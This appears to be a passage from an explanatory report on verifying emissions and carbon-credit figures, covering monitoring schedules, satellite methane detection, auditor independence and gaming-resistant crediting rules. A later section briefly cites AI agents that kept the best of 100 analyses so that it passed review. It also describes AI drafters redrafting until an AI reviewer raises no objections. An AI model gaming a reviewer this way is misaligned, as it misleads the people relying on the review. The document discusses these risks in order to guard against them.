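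Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings of airborne particles to compare monitored and unmonitored days. The data covered 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. In simplified form, the calculation was

log(particles) = β × (1 if monitoring is off, 0 if it is on) + controls

where β is approximately the proportional gap, and the controls include weather, season and location. A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often, so ordinary weekly patterns can't explain the result. Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and nearly vanished when the air had recently been clean.

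Several placebo tests support Zou's explanation. Satellite readings showed no six-day pattern around sites that monitored every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured toxic pollutants on the same calendar but had no legal limits to enforce. Zou also followed 490 places where a one-in-six-day monitor shut down. The gap between monitored and unmonitored days had been about 2.1%, and it closed after the shutdown. Pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and hardly changed on the others, so monitoring had apparently led to brief cuts in pollution rather than a shift from one day to another.

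Local governments may have helped. They issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. The warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings studied.

Issuing a warning is legal and reduces pollution that day, but it also biases the official average. If monitors run one day in six and pollution is 7% higher on the other days, the true average is about 5.8% higher than the monitored one. If the gap in the satellite data applies equally to particles near the ground, a county that recorded an average of 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre would have had a true average of 15.3, above the limit of 15 that applied at the time. Zou's evidence is consistent with legal adaptation to a poorly designed schedule and doesn't identify any factory that broke the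 law.

### A newer test of the same gap

The EPA Office of Inspector General repeated the comparison with data from 2014 to 2020. Its *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that estimated particle levels were about 9% higher when one-in-three-day sites were offline and 4% higher when daily sites were offline. Results for one-in-six-day sites were inconclusive. Zou, by contrast, found a gap of less than 0.3% around one-in-three-day sites, too small to distinguish from zero.

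Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Zou compared scheduled monitoring days with unscheduled ones and controlled for weather, season and location. The Inspector General compared days when monitors were actually on with days when they were off, without those controls, and included wildfires and other exceptional events. A daily monitor is offline only when something goes wrong or a technician is working on it, so its offline days aren't a random selection. The Inspector General acknowledged that this method may have made the estimates inaccurate.

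Its site-by-site results are more persuasive. Among 423 sites that ran intermittently, 168 had a statistically significant difference between online and offline days. The air was worse on offline days at 151 of these and better at 17. Random noise should have produced a roughly even split, as it did for daily monitors, with 22 worse on offline days and 24 better. Applying each site's gap would move 31 sites, most of them intermittent, from meeting the current particle limit to exceeding it.

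EPA replied that its own analyses didn't support these findings, but it didn't share those analyses with the Inspector General. It had already stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024, and it promised an internal screening tool by January 2026. The problem is also shrinking, because the share of sites that run intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

Keeping the dates secret doesn't help if a firm can see the monitor's readings. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received readings from the state at five-minute intervals and allegedly changed its emissions to lower the pollution recorded nearby. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access, then withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation.

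### Chinese power plants and a tighter limit

Continuous monitoring doesn't prevent false reports either. China gave coal-fired power plants until July 2014 to meet new limits on sulphur dioxide, which fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most places and 50 in the more polluted and populous "key regions". *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compares the plants' hourly reports with satellite readings over the surrounding area. The comparison covers 35 plants, each with at least half of the coal-fired generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

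| | Other regions | Key regions |
|---|---|---|
| New limit, mg per cubic metre | 200 | 50 |
| Change in reported concentration | −28% | −40% |
| Change in satellite reading | −19% | No detectable change |

(The paper gives these changes in log points, in which the 40% fall appears as 51.)

The satellite readings also include sulphur dioxide from other sources, so they should fall by less than a single plant's emissions. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the nearby capacity, the reported and satellite-measured falls outside the key regions were almost equal, at about 27 log points each. The satellite could evidently detect a real reduction, but it detected none in the key regions, where plants faced the toughest limit and reported the largest fall.

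The evidence for the key regions comes from only 190 monthly observations. The 95% range for the satellite change runs from a fall of about 17% to a rise of 22%, so a small real improvement is possible. Karplus and colleagues found no increase at other nearby factories that could have hidden a larger improvement.

The study describes misreporting as plausible but doesn't prove it. Plants in the key regions reported much better compliance after gaps in their data that lasted 19 days on average, which could be a sign of manipulation. But plants could also have moved production to dirtier units that had no monitor. That would game an incomplete monitoring system, but the reported readings could still be accurate. Fraud was probably not universal, because reported compliance in the key regions fell from 100% to about 50% of hours when the new limit took effect, and many plants openly reported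 exceeding it.

### How satellites and aircraft measure methane

Methane is well suited to measurement by outsiders because a large leak forms a plume that instruments can detect from above. The gas absorbs sunlight at particular infrared wavelengths. An instrument on a satellite or aircraft records sunlight reflected from the ground, and software compares the brightness at those wavelengths with the brightness at others nearby. The more light is missing, the more methane lies along the light's path. Repeating this for every pixel produces a map of methane above the background level. Aircraft fly closer to the ground than satellites, so they can usually detect smaller leaks. Some aircraft carry a laser instead of relying on sunlight, and others fly through the plume and sample the air directly.

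A map shows how much methane is in the air but not how fast it is escaping. One common way to estimate the rate is

emission rate = wind speed × mass of methane in the plume / length of the plume

Suppose a plume is 1,000 metres long and contains 100 kilograms of methane, and the wind speed is estimated at 3 metres a second (invented figures). The estimated emission rate is 0.3 kilograms a second, or 1,080 kilograms an hour. If the wind was actually blowing at 4 metres a second, the rate was 1,440 kilograms an hour. The analyst often has to take the wind speed from a weather model, and any percentage error in it causes the same percentage error in the emission rate, however good the image is.

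### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can rank images, outline plumes and estimate emission rates. Germain (2026), in *GHGSat CEO*, describes the ranking step at GHGSat, a company whose satellites observe millions of facilities a year. A model estimates how likely each observation is to contain an emission, and the company processes those with the highest estimates first. Staff confirm the emissions before the customer gets an alert. Germain runs the company and is making a case for AI, but the arrangement is sensible when there are far more images than people can examine.

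Human confirmation removes false alarms but doesn't recover plumes that the model ranked too low for anyone to look at. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 images contain a plume, and the model flags 90% of those and 2% of the empty images, staff receive 2,880 images. They reject the 1,980 empty ones and confirm 900 plumes. All the confirmed alerts are correct, but the other 100 plumes are missed. If staff also checked a random 1,000 of the unflagged images, they would expect to find about one missed plume. Measuring the miss rate therefore requires either checking a very large number of unflagged images or testing the model on images where the plume locations are already known.

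A network that outlines plumes learns to distinguish methane from surfaces that absorb similar wavelengths. Confirmed plumes are scarce, so developers can add simulated ones to real images for training. A network can also estimate the emission rate from the plume's shape and brightness. If the simulations cover only moderate winds and flat ground, a good score on simulated plumes is weak evidence that the network will perform well on a leak in a valley on a gusty day. As with forest maps, the rate estimates will also tend to be too high for small leaks and too low for large ones.

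### What standard factors leave out

Emissions inventories often rely on multiplication instead of measurement:

reported emissions = number of devices × standard emission factor

An emission factor is an average for one kind of device, perhaps from an old survey. Suppose an operator has 1,000 wells and the factor is 1 kilogram of methane an hour, so the operator reports 1,000 kilograms an hour. But 990 of the wells emit 0.8 kilograms an hour each, and the other ten have faults and emit 100 each. The true total is 1,792 kilograms an hour, 79% more than reported. If the operator repairs the ten faults, actual emissions fall by more than half but the reported figure stays the same. It also stays the same if the operator lets another ten wells fail.

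A factor can be right on average if the survey behind it included enough faulty devices, but it still can't show which operators have them.

An inventory can also understate emissions because it excludes a source. Yona, in *Emissions Omissions*, writes that scientific estimates of global greenhouse gas emissions are at least 30% higher than the totals national governments account for. That figure is not limited to methane, and Yona is partly concerned with what governments decide to count. California, for example, left wildfires out of the inventory it uses to track progress towards its targets, although their average emissions roughly equal those of all the state's diesel vehicles. An analyst who compares satellite data with an inventory therefore has to check that both cover the same sources before calling the difference an error.

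### Testing the detectors with blind releases

In a controlled-release test, a crew releases gas through a meter and a satellite or aircraft team estimates the rate. The test is blind if the team doesn't know the true rate until it has submitted its estimates. The crew should also include periods with no release, since a team that always reports a plume would otherwise have a perfect detection record.

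The results should show how often the team detects a leak of a given size, how often it reports one that isn't there, and how far its estimates are from the metered rates. A single "detection limit" can obscure how detection varies with leak size. A team might detect 90% of releases at 200 kilograms an hour, 50% at 100 and 10% at 50 (invented figures), and a brochure could give any of those release rates as the limit.

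Estimates near the detection limit tend to be too high, because a plume that looks larger than it is has a better chance of being detected. Suppose many leaks each emit 100 kilograms an hour, the estimates have a standard deviation of 40, and the team reports only estimates above 100. It will report half the leaks, at an average of 132 kilograms an hour. That average is about a third too high, but the reported total is 34% too low because the other half of the leaks are missing. A test report that gives errors only for detected releases will include the overestimates but not the emissions missed.

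Even in a blind test, the team knows it is being tested. It usually knows the place and date too, so it can assign its best analysts, look hard at one spot and wait for the weather forecast. In routine work it has to search thousands of sites. The release site may also be flat, bright and free of other sources, which makes detection easier. A fairer test would include unannounced releases among the team's normal observations and have its ordinary staff and software process them. As with soil cores, a team that retunes its software on the results needs fresh releases for its next test.

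### Small leaks, clouds and short visits

An image with no plume means only that emissions were below what the instrument could detect at that moment. On the example gas field, an instrument with a limit of 90 kilograms an hour could detect the ten faulty wells but none of the other 990. Its total would be 1,000 kilograms an hour, the same as the inventory's figure, and both totals would miss 44% of the true emissions. Agreement between an outside measurement and a report is reassuring only if the two are unlikely to share an error or to be wrong by the same amount for different reasons.

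Instruments that use reflected sunlight also need daylight and a reasonably clear view. Cloud prevents some observations, and dark or uneven ground makes others less reliable. If cloud is more common in the season when a facility emits most, the yearly average from clear days will be too low. The analyst should therefore report failed observations separately from clear ones that showed no plume.

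Satellite passes are so brief that they can give a misleading picture of a single site's annual emissions. Suppose a facility emits 1,000 kilograms an hour for 5% of the time and nothing otherwise, which adds up to about 438 tonnes a year. A satellite passing during a leak would measure 1,000 kilograms an hour, and multiplying that by the 8,760 hours in a year would give 8,760 tonnes, 20 times too much. Most passes would find nothing, and even 20 passes in clear skies at random times would have a 36% chance of missing every leak.

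Snapshots are much better for estimating emissions from a large group than from a single facility. If a satellite observes 1,000 such facilities once each, it should find about 50 of them leaking, and their combined rate will usually be within about 14% of the true total, leaving aside measurement error. A regulator could use that total to check an inventory for the whole group, but it would be a poor basis for charging any one facility by the tonne.

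Comparing reported figures with satellite measurements assumes that facilities don't time their emissions around the satellite. Operators can't control when a satellite passes over, but they can predict it. The one in Zou's study passed over at about 10:30 every morning. An operator could vent gas at night, when an instrument that relies on sunlight can't detect it. Combining several satellites with unannounced flights makes avoidance harder, and a few night-time measurements with lasers or ground sensors could show whether operators are avoiding the daytime ones.

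### When the outside model learned from the reports

An outside model may also depend on the figures it is supposed to check. Suppose a company trains a model to estimate emissions from satellite images and uses the plants' own reports as the correct answers. If every plant under-reports by 20%, the model will learn to underestimate by 20%, and the two sets of figures will agree. Testing the model on plants left out of the training data won't reveal the error, because their reports are low too.

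The model can still help find plants that underreport. If most plants report honestly but one reports half its true emissions, the model may reveal the gap by estimating what a plant of that kind would normally emit.

The EPA Office of Inspector General faced a version of this problem when it used a deep-learning model to check whether ground monitors gave a fair picture of particle pollution. The model combined satellite and weather data with readings from those monitors, so it had less direct information about the air near an intermittent site on days when the monitor was off. Depending on how it filled in those days, it could have created or hidden part of the gap. Zou avoided most of this risk by using the least processed satellite product available, which gave a coarser measurement of the whole column of air.

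Before relying on an outside figure, a reviewer should ask for a list of the data used to train and calibrate the model behind it. For methane, metered releases are better for this purpose than company reports because the true rate is known. The reviewer can also compare the model's estimates with and without the reported data. If adding that data moves the estimates towards the reports, their agreement isn't independent evidence.

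The accuracy required of the outside figure depends on its use. A confirmed plume is enough to send an inspector to a site, even if the estimated emission rate could be wrong by half. The inspector can look for the leak, find out when it began and examine the operator's records. A payment or fine calculated by the tonne needs a defensible emission rate and duration, with a stated uncertainty range for each.

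## Auditing the model and keeping the auditor independent

An outside measurement can show that a reported figure is wrong, but it rarely shows why. To find out, someone has to examine the model and how its builders arrived at it. A verification body that only checks whether the developer followed the accepted method will miss many of the failures described so far. An auditor who asks for the right records and runs a few tests could catch more of them. But in most carbon programmes the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to examine the work too closely.

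### What to ask for and what to do with it

The auditor should start with the raw training data, including who took each measurement, where and when, and which laboratory or instrument produced the result. Comparing these records with the test data shows whether the training and test measurements came from the same fields. A map of the soil cores shows whether any soil type is missing. For an emissions model, the origin of the data shows whether the model was trained on the plants' own reports. The records can't prove that a measurement took place, because a contractor who invents cores carefully will leave plausible records. The auditor should therefore ask the laboratory for its own copies of some randomly chosen results, and have another crew take cores at a few of the same points.

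The record of every specification tried is the hardest item to check, since the auditor can't see what the developer left out. Cloud-computing bills can reveal gaps. If the record lists three training runs and the bill covers 300, the developer needs to explain the difference. The auditor can also build a set of reasonable specifications and see where the submitted figure falls among their estimates. Suppose the example farm's auditor tries 50, and their estimates of the gain average 1.5 tonnes per hectare with a standard deviation of 0.5. The developer, who picked the best of 20, submitted 2.43, which is 1.86 standard deviations above that average. If the estimates follow a bell curve, an analyst who chose one specification without seeing the results would get a figure at least that high about 3% of the time. That is a good reason to ask how the developer chose, but it isn't proof, because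 about 30 of every 1,000 honest projects would look just as suspicious.

The digital fingerprint described earlier reveals changes made after the developer freezes the model. The version history records earlier changes, including any made after a failed test. But engineers can work outside the official history and copy in only the version they like, and whoever controls the history can often rewrite it. Regular copies held by someone else would expose changes to the history, but not work done outside it.

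With the code and data, the auditor should rerun the whole calculation from the raw inputs and check whether it reproduces the reported figure. A rerun can expose manual adjustments, missing files and figures that came from a different version. It can't expose bias, because a biased model gives the same wrong answer every time. Training a neural network usually starts from random values, so the auditor should also retrain it from several starting points. If the estimated gain ranges from 1.3 to 1.9 tonnes per hectare and the developer submitted 1.9, the starting point was another choice the developer could have used to raise the figure.

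An auditor can learn more by changing a model's inputs than by reproducing its output. The turbine model described earlier, which responds only to load, could pass all of EPA's statistical tests, but an auditor could expose it in minutes by holding the load steady and changing every other input. On the example farm, the auditor could raise every field's winter greenness by 10% and leave the other inputs alone. If the model then adds half a tonne of carbon per hectare, farmers can earn credits by planting whatever looks green from space. The auditor should also push inputs outside the validated range, for instance by simulating a drier summer than any in the training data. A good model will give a warning or widen its prediction interval, while a bad one may do neither. These tests can't show what the right answer would be in a very dry summer, which has to be established by measurement.

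After the model is approved, the auditor needs a log of every change to it and should run each new version alongside the old one on the same data. Five updates that each raise the total by 2% will together raise it by about 10%, though each might be too small to need approval. The log should also cover changes to data from other companies. If a satellite operator reprocesses its images, the carbon total can shift even if the developer's code stays the same.

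### The Gujarat experiment

Most of these steps call for judgement. The auditor has to decide how many laboratory results to request, and whether to believe the explanation for the 300 training runs. If the developer can replace the auditor next year, the auditor has a reason to decide in the developer's favour and to keep the audit cheap. Even without bribery, auditors who ask fewer questions will get more of the work if developers prefer them.

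The strongest evidence that payment matters comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, many plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already contained safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

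Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them into a new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
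- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

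Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors. Those auditors didn't know this might happen, and the results didn't affect their pay.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler exhaust, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, presumably because a reading there is less conspicuous than a very low one.

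| | Plant hired the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

(The last row shows how much more often the auditors reported compliance than the back-checks did, in percentage points.)

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the back-checks found. Some audit firms worked under both systems, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that firms reported higher pollution under the new one. The improvement therefore can't be due to more honest firms joining the new system.

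Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its utilities cut off at least once as a penalty.

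The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win business without random assignment. They also have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. In both systems, plants knew the audit dates in advance and could clean up for the visit.

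### Would it work for carbon credits?

Carbon auditing shows signs of a similar problem. *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025), a paper from the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., cites Coglianese and Giles's study of 95 Verra projects that turned out to have greatly inflated their credits. Of the 33 auditors active under Verra in December 2024, 21 had approved at least one of these projects. This count is less damning than it looks, because a firm that audits many projects will probably approve a bad one eventually, and an honest auditor can approve inflated credits if the accepted method allows them.

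In China, developers split large rice-growing operations into dozens of nearly identical projects, each just small enough to qualify for a method meant for small projects. Many won approval on the same day, and some farmers told investigators they had never heard of them. Verra later revoked 37 of the projects and suspended four audit firms from agriculture and forestry work.

ICVCM's *Oversight of Validation and Verification Bodies* (2026) recommends that programmes rotate both audit firms and individual auditors, restrict firms from consulting for developers they audit, and have developers pay much of the fee before the outcome is known. It also recommends that programmes set guidelines for how many days an audit should take, which would make suspiciously cheap audits easier to spot. Finally, it recommends barring developers from changing auditors while findings remain unresolved, which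 would stop them from shopping around for a favourable opinion.

These measures are sensible, but most of them leave the developer in charge of the next contract. Paying in advance protects only the current year's fee. Auditors in Gujarat were already rotated and could lose their licences, yet they still filed false reports. The people ICVCM consulted discussed having programmes pay auditors directly but didn't recommend it. They thought either arrangement could work if carefully designed, and noted that changing who pays doesn't remove every conflict of interest.

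They had a point, because a carbon programme isn't a neutral payer. Ostfeld reports that issuance fees brought in $23 million in 2023, nearly 80% of Verra's revenue. The programme gains little from inflated credits on any one project. If the fee were 20 cents a credit (an invented figure), it would earn $11,000 from the example farm's 55,000 real credits and $17,820 if it issued the inflated 89,100. The extra $6,820 is tiny compared with the developer's extra million dollars. But a programme with strict auditors would issue fewer credits across all its projects and could lose developers to a rival.

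Under a closer copy of the Gujarat system, developers would pay into a fund run by a neutral third party, an idea also raised in ICVCM's discussions. The payment would depend on the project's size and complexity, not the number of credits, and the fund would assign a qualified auditor at random. This would be hard for one programme to introduce alone, because developers who disliked it could switch to another programme. ICVCM could reduce that problem by requiring this system of every programme that wants its quality label.

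Back-checks are harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later. A second team can take fresh random cores on a farm or measure new plots in a forest, but no team can remeasure a baseline. Another analyst can only recalculate it, which would expose a careless auditor but not a false assumption they both accepted.

The chance of getting caught also depends on how many audits each auditor does. An auditor who files false reports at ten plants, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, has an 89% chance of at least one back-check. With three projects, the chance is 49%. Because carbon audits are fewer and soil measurements are noisy, a programme would need to back-check a larger share of audits or judge each firm on its combined record over several years.

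Gujarat's auditors also did a different job: they measured pollution, whereas carbon auditors mainly check whether projects follow the rules. Independence would therefore help most where the rules are sound but developers ignore them. Ostfeld quotes researchers who blamed the worst over-crediting under Verra's older forest methods more on poor work by developers and auditors than on the written requirements. Where the written test is weak, as with the soil maps, auditors also need the authority to examine the model as described above.

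The Gujarat results are good evidence that changing how auditors are assigned and paid, together with back-checks, can make them more honest. They don't support predicting the same 80% fall in false reports for carbon programmes. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished violators, and many carbon programmes can do little more than refuse credits or suspend a firm.

### Who answers for a model's errors?

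Suppose a developer buys a soil map from a technology company that trained its model on another firm's soil cores. The programme approved the method, and the auditor confirmed that the map passed. If the map is biased, each party can blame another.

ICVCM's survey on digital MRV, published in early 2026, suggests that this confusion is common. Of its 137 respondents, 74% found it unclear who was responsible for what, especially when a model or its data contained errors. Verification bodies were particularly concerned. Respondents also cited risks from poor data integrity and quality (58%), biased models (39%), opaque tools (38%) and the loss of human oversight (35%).

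Many of the respondents build or sell these tools. Providers of financial, data or digital MRV infrastructure made up 41% of the sample and project developers 37%, with some overlap. They have a commercial reason to play down the risks, so the true level of concern could be higher. ICVCM also circulated the survey through carbon market networks, and the percentages describe only the people who chose to answer. Most were positive about the technology, with 72% expecting more transparency and 53% greater accuracy.

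Respondents asked for much of the evidence described earlier, including documented training data, version histories, rules for changing models, and records complete enough to reproduce each issuance of credits. They also wanted auditors who could review algorithms. They favoured general principles over rules tied to particular technologies and suggested that ICVCM's guidance be non-binding.

A working group is supposed to turn these suggestions into recommendations. ICVCM's *Building Integrity into Digital MRV* gave March 2026 as the date of the group's first meetings and listed AI, accountability and the role of auditors among the group's topics. In July, ICVCM's report on verification bodies still described the work as ongoing and left the group to consider how AI tools should fit into oversight. The group's recommendations won't bind any programme unless the council adopts them.

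According to ICVCM's survey summary, existing international standards also lagged behind how the market uses digital MRV, and revisions to ISO 14064 and ISO 14065 were in progress. ISO 14064 covers greenhouse gas accounting, and its third part explains how to verify a claim. ISO 14065 sets requirements for the organisations that do the verifying. ICVCM's July report still listed the 2020 edition of ISO 14065 as the existing one. Castro, who manages an association of verification bodies, and Howard, who works for an American accreditation body, had already asked what auditors and accreditation bodies would need to consider in *Digital Monitoring, Reporting and Verification, With an Outlook on the Required Changes* (2025).

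Accreditation is weak evidence that a firm can audit a model. According to ICVCM, assessors visit the firm's office, watch it carry out at least one audit and read one or two project files. The accreditation then lasts four or five years, subject to surveillance. A firm could be accredited on the basis of cookstove projects, for example, without ever having examined a machine-learning model, although accreditation covers only the technical sectors it names. Anyone judging a modelled figure should ask who on the audit team has built or tested similar models.

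According to SustainCERT's summary, the World Bank's *Technical Guidance Note on Standardizing Digital MRV in Carbon Markets* (2025) sets five criteria for judging a digital system: transparency, accuracy, cost-efficiency, scalability and accessibility. They don't include the independence of whoever applies them.

### When AI writes the submission and AI reviews it

Tanzania is about to test AI on the developer's side. Williams (2026) reports in *Tanzania to pilot AI that turns maps and field data into draft Verra submissions* that the country's National Carbon Monitoring Centre signed an agreement with Evercity, a climate-finance company, on 17 November 2026. They will choose one reforestation project and test whether AI can organise its maps and field measurements into a draft that Verra's digital system can accept. Evercity says investors could then trace the expected credits back to the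 original field records.

That would also be useful to auditors, if the links are correct. The partners haven't yet decided what would count as success. A workshop planned for February 2027 will cover this and who controls the data. A good measure would be how many numbers in a random sample from the draft match the field records when a person checks them. Williams's account relies on Evercity's release and the launch event, so it describes the company's hopes.

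Isometric's review tool already compares a project's paperwork with its protocol before a person reads it. ICVCM's participants expect similar tools to take over some desk work and leave auditors more time for site visits and analysis. Their report gives no figures for how many errors the tools find or miss. Verra's comparison of two cookstove projects covers only the speed of a digital process, not its accuracy.

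The closest measured result comes from the experiment by Miao and colleagues described earlier, in which AI and human reviewers both passed most of the analyses that agents had picked from 100 attempts. A better AI reviewer would still struggle to detect this selection unless it also received the other 99 attempts.

Using similar models to write and check a submission is also risky, because they may make the same mistakes. In an invented example, a drafting tool puts a serious error in 10% of submissions, and a reviewing tool catches 90% of the errors in a standard test. If the tools' mistakes are unrelated, 1% of submissions will still contain a serious error after review. But if both tools are built on the same language model, the reviewer might miss half of the drafter's errors, and the rate would be 5%. The reviewer's 90% score would still be accurate for the errors in the test, which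 people may have written rather than a model.

Ambiguous rules are a likely source of shared errors. Two copies of the same model would probably interpret Performance Specification 16's unclear wording on the bias test in the same way, and their agreement could look like confirmation. Using a different company's model for the review should help, though models trained on much the same text may still share errors. A person who reads the rule and the data before seeing either tool's answer is a more independent check.

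Developers with access to the reviewing tool can also optimise to it, redrafting a submission until the tool raises no objections. This is harmless when the tool checks for missing signatures. It is more worrying when the tool judges whether a baseline is plausible, because an AI drafter can try hundreds of explanations and keep the one the tool rates highest, without improving the baseline itself.

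Programmes can measure these risks by planting known errors. They could take old submissions, change a unit in one, duplicate some soil cores in another, and remove the least favourable test result from a third. They would then count the errors found by the AI, by human reviewers, and by both together. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Some of the errors should come from AI-written drafts, since a similar AI reviewer is most likely to miss those. The programme should keep the test set secret and replace it regularly.

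### How much can the developer keep secret?

Developers have fair reasons not to publish everything. Training data can be expensive to collect, and a competitor could copy a published model for free. Farmers may not want the carbon content of their fields on the internet. Publishing a model also shows people which inputs raise the figure, which makes gaming easier.

But secrecy has concealed serious errors. Outside researchers did much of the work that exposed over-crediting in forest projects, often with incomplete information. Ostfeld cites a Carbon Market Watch review, which found that none of the four largest programmes required full publication of the documents needed to check credit calculations. A developer can also claim trade secrecy to hide an embarrassing figure rather than to protect a valuable algorithm.

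Giving access only to the auditor is the simplest compromise. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and examines the code and data on a computer the developer can't alter and the auditor can't copy from. This would allow every check described at the start of this section. But the public has to trust an auditor whom the developer may have chosen, so the arrangement is much more convincing when someone else appoints the auditor. The programme should also be able to send in a second auditor without the developer's consent.

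A developer can publish some of the most useful information without enabling a competitor to rebuild the model: the number of test cores, the average error and its standard deviation, the number of specifications tried, and the effect of each update on the total.

Outside researchers could also send inputs to a locked copy of the model and receive its predictions, which would let them repeat the greenness test, for example, without seeing the code. The programme would need to limit the number of queries, because someone who collects enough predictions can train their own copy of the model. It would also have to stop developers and farmers from using the service to search for profitable inputs, perhaps by registering users and publishing their results only after the crediting period.

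If information loses its commercial value with time, the programme can hold the files and release them after a few years. Researchers could then check old credits against newer measurements. A developer who knows the full record will eventually become public also has a reason to keep it in order from the start.

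## Setting credits and penalties when the measurement can be gamed

Auditors will miss some errors even if nobody pressures them, so the payment rule matters too. It determines how much a developer earns for each extra tonne reported, and how much it loses if that tonne turns out not to exist. Credit programmes generally issue one credit for each tonne measured, perhaps after a small deduction. Heyen and Holtel find that when developers can influence the measurement, the best rule generally gives less than one extra credit for each extra tonne measured.

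### Accuracy and robustness

Heyen and Holtel model a programme that commits to a crediting rule in advance, knowing that developers will respond to it. In their model, the programme should rely more on a project's own data when measurements are more accurate or harder to game. It should rely less on that data when the credit price is higher, because gaming then pays more, or when developers differ more in their ability to game. Even when gaming is prohibitively difficult, random error is reason enough to credit less than one for one. Heyen and Holtel illustrate the model with cookstove projects, using independent reassessments of the credits, and discuss what data a programme would need to apply it.

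In *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to predict soil carbon from the light reflected by 37,280 European soil samples. Seven of the eight predicted more carbon in drier soil, so a landowner could raise the predicted carbon by drying the site before the measurement. The researchers estimated how much simulated changes in moisture shifted each model's prediction, then compared ways of combining the eight predictions.

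An average that gave more weight to the more precise models had a typical error of 24% when nobody cheated, but it overstated carbon by 57% under the strongest manipulation. Another method relied on moisture affecting some models more than others. If estimates rise sharply in the sensitive models but hardly at all in the insensitive ones, the soil is probably dry rather than rich in carbon. This method's bias stayed at about −1%, but its typical error was 57% even when nobody cheated. A programme that credits thousands of parcels might still prefer it, because its random errors would average out and its bias is small.

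The method can't detect an intervention that affects every model equally, because the effect looks exactly like a real gain. It also doesn't correct errors already in the models. When the researchers ran the trained models on altered light readings, the method gave figures 17 to 26% too high at every moisture level.

### A simplified crediting rule

A short calculation shows why the best rule credits less than one for one. It is a simplification, not Heyen and Holtel's own model. Its linear form comes from Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, who study decisions based on data that people can manipulate. For each project,

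signal = true value + noise + gaming

credits = a + b × signal

The programme chooses a, which is a fixed amount, and b, the number of credits for each extra unit of signal. Gaming gets more expensive the further a developer pushes it, so the developer stops where another unit would cost more than it earns. At a credit price of p, this gives

gaming = b × p × γ

where γ is the developer's gaming ability. Suppose the programme sets a so that credits are right on average, and that true values, noise and gaming ability are unrelated. The expected squared error in a project's credits is then

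(1 − b)² × V + b² × N + b⁴ × p² × G

where V is the variance of true values between projects, N is the variance of the noise and G is the variance of gaming ability. The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between projects, and it shrinks as b rises towards 1. The other two terms grow with b. The gaming term grows fastest, because a higher b encourages more gaming and also pays more for each unit of it. The sum is smallest when

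b × (V + N) + 2 × b³ × p² × G = V

The table uses invented values of 1 for V and 0.25 for N. The gaming term is p² × G, so doubling the price quadruples it.

| Case | Gaming term | Best b | Squared error at the best b | Squared error if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gaming | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Gaming, price doubled | 2 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 2.25 |

The price also affects which improvement reduces the error more. In the second case, halving the noise variance cuts the squared error by 16% and halving the variance in gaming ability cuts it by 14%. At the doubled price, the figures are 7% and 15%. A programme that expects prices to rise should therefore spend more on making the measurement harder to game.

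Average gaming ability doesn't appear in the error formula because the programme can lower *a* to remove an overstatement that all projects share. It can only do this if it knows the average overstatement, which requires independent measurements such as random soil cores.

Frankel and Kartik's main result concerns the temptation to change the rule after the programme sets it. With b at 0.61, independent measurements would show that each extra unit of signal goes with about 0.70 units of true value, and developers could fairly say that the programme was underusing its data. But raising b would encourage more gaming and make the signal less informative. If the programme kept updating b to match the latest data, b would settle at about 0.68. In this example the extra error is only 3%, so keeping b at 0.61 matters much less than allowing for gaming in the first place.

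### Who loses under a flatter rule

Honest developers with unusually good projects lose most. Suppose farms gain 1.5 tonnes of carbon per hectare on average and gaming adds 0.2 to the average signal (invented figures). With b at 0.61,

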